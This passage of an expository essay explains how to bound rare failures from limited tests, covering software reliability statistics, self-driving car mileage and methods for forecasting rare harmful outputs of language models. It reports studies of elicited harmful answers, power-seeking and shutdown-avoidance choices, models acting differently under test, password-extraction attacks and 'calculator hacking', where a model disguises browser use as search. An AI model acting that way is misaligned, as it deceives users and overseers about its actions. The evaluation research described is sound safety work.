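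The disproofs in the earlier sections are hard to classify for a similar reason. Odlyzko and te Riele showed that the Mertens conjecture is false without finding a number that violates it. Leech and colleagues count a disproof of a universal statement as a general proof unless it is a counterexample, so their 21% could leave out such results.

A false conjecture also need not fail only at a huge number. Many of the recent counterexamples are not numbers. One is a *non-sofic group*, an algebraic structure that finite rearrangements cannot approximate in a certain way. Nobody had been checking such groups in order to find the first failure.

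Suppose that a fifth of newly proposed conjectures about numbers are false, and that one in twenty of the false ones has its first exception beyond the checked range. Then out of 100 conjectures, 80 are true and one is false but passes the check, so about 1.2% of those that pass are false. If half of the false ones have their first exception beyond that range, 10 false conjectures pass, and about 11% of those that pass are false. The one in twenty and the half are invented, because nobody seems to have counted how many false conjectures have their first exception beyond the checked range.

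The one-fifth figure is itself a doubtful starting point. Problems become famous partly because they have survived attempts to refute them, so the published figure already reflects some of the effect of passing checks. It also covers only resolved problems. If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, fewer than a fifth of the conjectures still open will turn out to be false.

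## Critical software and self-driving cars: how much failure-free testing is enough

When a conjecture has been checked up to some number, nobody knows how likely the check was to find an exception if one exists. A software tester can calculate the chance of finding a failure, for any given failure rate, if the test inputs are drawn at random from those the software receives in use. If the software fails on a fraction p of these inputs, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

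For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996. So if the failure rate were above about 3/n, the chance of n clean tests would be below 5%. After n clean tests, statisticians say the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After n tests without a failure, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n also depends on how likely the system was to be bad before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%. If most systems of this kind are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

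Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 representative queries without a failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so if it handles a billion queries a day, it could fail up to 300,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day would take 3 billion tests without a failure, or three days of its entire traffic, and someone would have to judge every answer.

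The target for aircraft is even stricter. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives this target as at most one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

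Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems, so the target is less excessive than it sounds.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

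Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about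 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance could be as high as about one in 100.

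Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are hard for every programmer, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Testers could measure the joint failure rate directly, but that rate has to be extremely low, so measuring it takes as long as testing a single extremely reliable program.

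A good development method does not solve the problem either. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, a standard Bayesian formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will also be reliable enough. For ten successes, that is about 92%, and it is hard to be sure that even those ten products were reliable enough.

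Bishop and colleagues report that Western civil aviation authorities do not ask for statistical evidence about design faults and instead accept compliance with guidelines on good practice. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, asks for independent evidence that includes statistical testing. In the early 1990s, British guidelines told nuclear plant designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which forced them to add other layers of protection.

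In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their argument about 20 years after making it. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, which made it more important to know whether the simulator and the pass-or-fail judgements were right. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

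### An even chance of another run as long

The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also answers a more practical question: how likely is a system that has run without failure for a time T to run for a further time t? Suppose every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand. A system with rate λ gets through the test with probability e^(−λT), so the clean run multiplies the weight of each λ by this factor. After rescaling, the density is Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t over all values of λ gives

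∫ e^(−λt) · Te^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. An even chance of another billion hours requires a billion clean hours first.

Treating all failure rates as equally plausible is only one way to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low rates and raises the probability from one half to 71%. A prior uniform in the logarithm of the rate, all the way down to zero, would make it almost certain before any testing that the system never fails. The choice of prior matters for the same reason it mattered whether a tester of Pólya's conjecture drew numbers uniformly in x or in log x.

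### How far a self-driving car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-test formula to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

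The same formula gives much shorter distances for injuries and crashes, because human drivers have them more often.

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

So a fleet can drive enough miles to support a claim about injuries while providing almost no evidence about deaths. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, none of them fatal. But at the average rate of deaths per mile, human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of covering that distance without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) puts the distance driven by Waymo's self-driving cars at more than 20 million miles. Human drivers would still have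 an 80% chance of covering 20 million miles without a death.

Comparisons of injuries and crashes have a different weakness because people don't report every injury or crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that counting unreported crashes would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A fleet that reports every minor collision could therefore look worse than human drivers even if it crashes less often.

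Real fleets will also have some deaths, so they must be driven farther to measure their safety. If a fleet's death rate is close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far.

In a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's defence of this reasoning. Strigini considers the conclusion right if distance driven without accidents is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

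### When the true failure rate can be above 3/n

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for correlation by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the one before it failed. If this is 90%, failures come in runs averaging ten, so runs start a tenth as often as failures occur. This makes a clean record much more likely at the same failure rate, and the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. For the chatbot, 10,000 clean tests would now be consistent with up to 3 million failures a day.

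Correlation can also come from how testers choose the inputs. If the 10,000 queries are rewordings of 100 originals, and the chatbot treats all versions of a query alike, there are only 100 independent tests and the limit is 3%. In a car, software may make many decisions within a few seconds. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an invented log for a safety monitor, in which six successive decisions occur while the speed stays between 14.5 and 15.1 metres per second. Counting these as six independent tests would overstate the evidence.

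Testers must also be able to recognise failures. If a grader misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. It can be hard to tell whether a decision by the safety monitor was a failure, because after the car brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to simulate it.

Even a correct count of failures may not be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad consider a record of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total number of errors, an assessor cannot tell whether all four were missed dangers. They found that people who try to use such a record cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

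The mix of test inputs must also match the mix in use. Suppose the chatbot fails only on one kind of query, which makes up one in 1,000 test queries but one in ten queries in use. The 10,000 tests include about ten such queries, and ten clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% on that kind. The overall failure rate in use could then be 2.6%, or 26 million failures a day, nearly 90 times the limit from the formula. Even a perfect match won't make the limit reliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

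Finally, the formula applies to one fixed version of the software. A fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so without further evidence every change sets n back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini describe large systems that engineers had fixed so many times that another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Using what people knew before the test

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. Bayesian inference can include other evidence, such as a mathematical proof about part of the program, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which hardly anyone can justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, then calculate the worst result consistent with it.

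Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a probability P that the software has no relevant fault. Otherwise it fails at some unknown rate q. Let y = (1 − q)ⁿ be the chance that the faulty software passes n tests. After n clean tests, the probability of n more clean uses is

(P + (1 − P)y²) / (P + (1 − P)y).

If q is high, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if q is very low, the fault will probably not cause a failure in the next n uses. The worst value of q lies in between, where the probability of no failure in those n uses is 2√P/(1 + √P). With P at 50%, this is 83%.

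The table below extends the calculation to shorter and longer periods. Its first row uses the formula T/(T + t), and the other rows give the guaranteed minimum.

| Prior belief | A tenth as long again | As long again | Ten times as long | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally plausible | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% chance of no fault | 90% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% chance of no fault | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
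| 90% chance of no fault | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

The gain is largest over long periods, because software without faults never fails. Even a 10% chance that the software has no faults makes a failure-free run ten times as long more likely than in the first row.

The remaining chance of a fault still matters. Strigini (2025) considers a system that engineers have "proved" to have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the chance that the proof is wrong.

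A thousand missions without failure would almost rule out a risk of one in 100, but a system with a risk of one in 1,000 could easily complete them. If nobody knows how bad the system is when the proof is wrong, the worst case is a risk close to one in 1,000. The overall risk after the failure-free missions is then about 4 in 100,000. This is far higher than the "proved" figure, but 25 times lower than before the missions and about 75 times lower than the 3/n limit for 1,000 tests.

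The hard part is justifying P. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on earlier products of the same process, or on how many faults the same checks caught in the past. But nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, and the new one may differ from them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where the safety assessment before operation was badly wrong.

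An assumption that seems pessimistic can also make assessors overconfident. If they assume that any fault would make the software fail almost every time, a single clean test is enough to show that there is no fault. The worst-case assumption therefore depends on the test results and on the question, and assessors have to recalculate it when either changes.

### The same method for self-driving cars

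Nobody can plausibly claim that a car controlled by machine learning has no faults, so Zhao and colleagues replace "no fault" with a target death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Assessors might have some confidence θ that the car meets this target, for example because it has a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

In the worst case, a car that misses the target is only just worse than the average human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell apart from a good one. The number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is then

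n = log(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the target. With θ at 90%, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With θ at 10%, it is 476 million. At 50%, it is 273 million, almost the same as theirs.

The reduction in required miles is smaller than it looks, because the assessor starts with 90% confidence and the 69 million miles raise it only to 95%. An assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. No number of miles can support a claim that the car is better than the target, because nothing in the prior supports that claim.

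Suppose a tester is 90% sure before testing that the chatbot fails at most once in a million queries. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester could be 95% sure that it fails fewer than 76,000 times a day, compared with the earlier limit of 300,000. But it is hard to see what evidence would justify that initial 90% confidence.

A strong prior also makes a failure more damaging. With θ at 90%, about 186 million miles without a death would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the death rate is below 4.12 per billion miles. One death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what a uniform prior would require. This happens because a car that meets the target might be almost perfect, which would make a death very unlikely, so a death counts heavily against the car having met the target.

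Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much of a good record carries over to a new version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles. If assessors are only 99% sure of that, it needs another 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because assessors were 90% sure that the old version met the target, but are only 80% sure that the new one is no worse than the old.

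Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the approach to decide how quickly to expand a fleet. A company limits the chance of an accident in the next stage of driving, rather than demonstrating a tiny accident rate before launch, and each accident-free stage justifies a longer one. If the prior chance of no fault is 50%, then by Strigini and Povyakalo's formula the chance of an accident in the next stage stays below 10% as long as that stage covers at most 46% of the distance driven so far. After an accident-free first year, a fleet of the same size could drive for another five and a half months before the next review. A fleet twice the size would cover that distance in less than three months.

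## Forecasting rare behaviour of language models from small tests

The calculations for software and cars count each test as a pass or a failure. A tester can often learn more than this about a language model, because its output is partly random. One query might produce harmful instructions once in a thousand attempts, and another once in a trillion. If the tester tries each query once, the model will probably pass both tests.

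Jones, Tong and colleagues call this chance the query's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure it for every query in a small test, then use the highest values to forecast the maximum among many more queries. Elicitation probabilities reveal near misses, as a plot of L(x)/√x would have for Pólya's conjecture.

The forecasts are useful because safety tests are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of completing a set of 313 prompts without a failure. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, by the 3/n rule.

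### Measuring the chance of an answer nobody has seen

If the bad output is one particular sentence, the tester can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to write it. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, each given the query and the tokens before it, to get the probability of the whole sentence. Measuring a chance of one in a billion therefore takes no more computation than measuring a chance of one in two. But the result doesn't include the probability of the model giving the same information in other words.

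The alternative is to sample many answers to the same query and count the bad ones. This can catch a bad answer however it is worded, but a sample of 100 will rarely include one if the probability of a bad answer is far below 1%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries from five small models trained to refuse such requests. The table compares these samples with a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely token.

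| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and at this scale even its rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the queries even if every answer were harmless.

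The probability of eliciting a behaviour also depends heavily on how a query is worded. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each query in 25 ways, none intended to trick the tested models. For one query, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low probability for one query is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

### From ten near misses to a forecast

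Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems says that if the maximum of a growing sample settles into a fixed distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution must be one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel type. In that case, the share S of queries that score above ψ falls roughly exponentially at the top of the range, so

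log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative.

The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores are of this type. Jones and colleagues argue that they are by analogy with training. A model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers train it for longer, and trying more queries and keeping the most effective one is also a kind of optimisation. Evidence for the assumption has to come from checking the forecasts.

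The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test queries from the same distribution as the queries in use, and find the score of each.
2. Take the ten highest scores. The share of queries above the i-th highest is estimated as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to log S against ψ for these ten points.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
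5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the tenth highest is one in 100 million. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.91. If the other eight points lie on the line between them, a is about −8.0 and b about −27.9. For a million queries, log n is 13.8, so Q is −1.76 and p is about one in 340.

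| Number of queries | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 1 in 12 |

The probabilities in the first three rows are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10^(−4.5). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, and the forecast assumes that this continues.

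The worst query accounts for only part of the risk, because many others are nearly as likely to produce a bad output. If users send each of the million queries once, the fitted line implies about a 3% chance of at least one bad output, ten times the chance from the worst query alone. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

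Fitting only ten points makes the forecast sensitive to chance. If the highest probability in the test had been one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would have been 4.5% instead of 0.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, who mostly worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. For the main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the *base* versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants, would respond to each query with a specific harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

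They compared the forecasts with a simpler baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
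| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the harmful answer, because the probability of the whole answer was usually tiny. The third row uses tests of 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Raising the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the method's error by 0.68 orders of magnitude but the baseline's by only 0.08, because more data doesn't help much if the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

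A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. These probabilities were already high enough to measure by sampling, which makes large errors less likely.

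The researchers also tested for unwanted actions, using 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had made the bad option the likelier one, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

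The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion assumes that the line stays straight for another factor of 1,000 beyond that. The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when they see what works.

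### When sampling sees nothing

In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had models always choose the most likely next token, so each input either always produced a given token or never did. They wanted to estimate the share of inputs that produce it when that share is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a problem they called *low-probability estimation*.

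Wu and Hilton used transformers, the standard type of language model, with only one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random pieces of Python code ending in a colon. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually find no examples of the rare behaviour. To find the true share of inputs that produced it, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution.

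One approach was *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a failure occurs only with inputs that contain a certain word, which appears in one input in 10,000. If the tester samples only inputs with that word and the model fails on 1% of them, the overall failure rate is 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. In general, each sampled failure counts as

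(probability of the input in use) / (probability of the input in the test).

Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One chose each token separately, favouring tokens that raised the model's score for the target output. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that have an effect only together.

The other approach extrapolated from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. The better of the two methods split each final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then paired every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real input in the sample did. The method assumes the two parts are independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

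Both versions of importance sampling beat both activation methods. The random-walk version was the better of the two on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Of the activation methods, pairing parts of the activations did better than fitting a normal distribution to the model's output scores, which was barely better than giving the same estimate every time.

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of any given output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton therefore still considered activation methods promising, even though those methods had performed worse than importance sampling.

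The ranking of methods also depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before comparing them, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that testers would not have the true probabilities in practice. They developed a new activation method and a scoring rule that works without the adjustment. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's pairing method could do better, because it tends to estimate too high.

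### Making the failure common first

Later researchers applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues altered the activations of a safety-trained model so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled its answers and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

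They also used these estimates to forecast the worst of a new set of queries, and the forecasts were good. But they had split 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries at random into a test set and a deployment set. Nearly every original query would therefore have had rewordings in both sets, so this did not test the forecasts on new kinds of request.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied failures that *fine-tuning*, or further training, had made rarer. In one example, they fine-tuned a model to write code that compares passwords without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand samples would typically contain no failures, but they point out that this result doesn't establish the failure rate.

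Their method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning. For each possible next token, it sets

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the base model. Larger values push the model further away from what it learned in fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, the example model failed in 124 of 1,024 samples. The token probabilities in those failures also show how fast the failure rate changes with α, and the method extends this trend back to −1.

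In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled answers, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. It works only if undoing the fine-tuning makes the failure common and the tester has the token probabilities of both models.

An outside tester can often see only a model's answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the frequency of rare behaviour from those answers, by working towards it in stages. For example, a tester could keep the tenth of prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations that produce answers at least as long, and keep the top tenth again. Four such stages reach answers so long that only one in 10,000 of the original prompts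 would produce them. The researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers, sometimes with as few as 200 queries. They generated the prompts with a formula that turns random numbers into tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Concentrating the test on difficult inputs can also distinguish models that look equally good. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with variations of school maths problems. On one type of problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. Both would probably get a perfect score on an ordinary test of a few hundred questions.

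### Replaying real conversations

These estimates apply to real use only if the test queries resemble what users send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took queries from earlier use of ChatGPT. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages, discarded the old model's reply, and had the new model write another. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing sexual content that the rules forbid. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those from the simulation.

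OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor after a release, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the replay could be compared with a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the test 54%.

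For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and these large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The main cause of this gap was that the replay environment did not behave like the real product. When they removed that source of error, the largest error for any category was a factor of about 2.5.

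An accurate test environment is harder to build when the model edits files and uses online services, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model lacked this extra information.

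People outside the company can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

Replaying conversations estimates ordinary failure rates well, but it is still sampling. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replayed ones, though it would happen about 100 times in a billion. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask a more capable new model to do.

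### Failures that leave no trace in the test

Extreme-value forecasts are meant for this rarer range, but they assume that the worst queries in use follow the same pattern as the worst in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate three sources of error:

- **Chance.** The highest scores in a small test vary from one sample to another.
- **Curvature.** The line may bend beyond the test. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a line through the levels that 1% and 0.1% of queries exceed would put the one-in-a-million level at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. The true level is 4.8, so the forecast would be too high. With other distributions it would be too low.
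- **A missing kind of query.** The test may contain no example of the kind that causes the worst failures, which makes the forecast too low.

In the numerical example above, suppose that one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query. The ten highest scores would then be the same, and the forecast for the worst of a million queries would still be one in 340. But about ten of those million queries would use the trick, so a bad output would be almost certain. The line can fit all the available data and still give the wrong forecast for a much larger set of queries, just as Kotnik and van de Lune's curve fitted the known peaks of M(x)/√x but put the first Mertens exception far too late.

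Schwarzer and Niekum also found forecasts that were too low on real prompts. For WildChat prompts labelled "toxic", they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the highest probability among only 2,050 other prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from a test of 250.

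Research on repeated attacks gives another reason not to assume one curve fits every model. If each attempt at a query succeeds with probability p, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average of this chance over many queries often shrinks much more slowly, because some queries have a very low p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower decline to the distribution of p across queries, and finds that a version of Llama 3 8B without the necessary distribution did not show this slower decline. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that standard ways of fitting such curves predict poorly when samples are scarce.

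If common queries carry no information about rare ones, no method of extrapolating from them can help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In one experiment, the model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective at extracting it, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely.

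The training needed a safeguard because a forecast that is too low also becomes more accurate if the model gets worse. In a version that had no safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The method also needs examples of the rare prompts during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds they had trained on, so the results don't show that it would help with kinds of attack missing from the training.

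## Go programs that beat champions and lose to strange positions

Developers can train a system against a rare kind of failure only if they know it exists. Nobody seems to have known that people could exploit one kind of failure in the Go program KataGo until researchers trained another program to look for weaknesses.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and its June 2022 version was trained on about 57 million of these games. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

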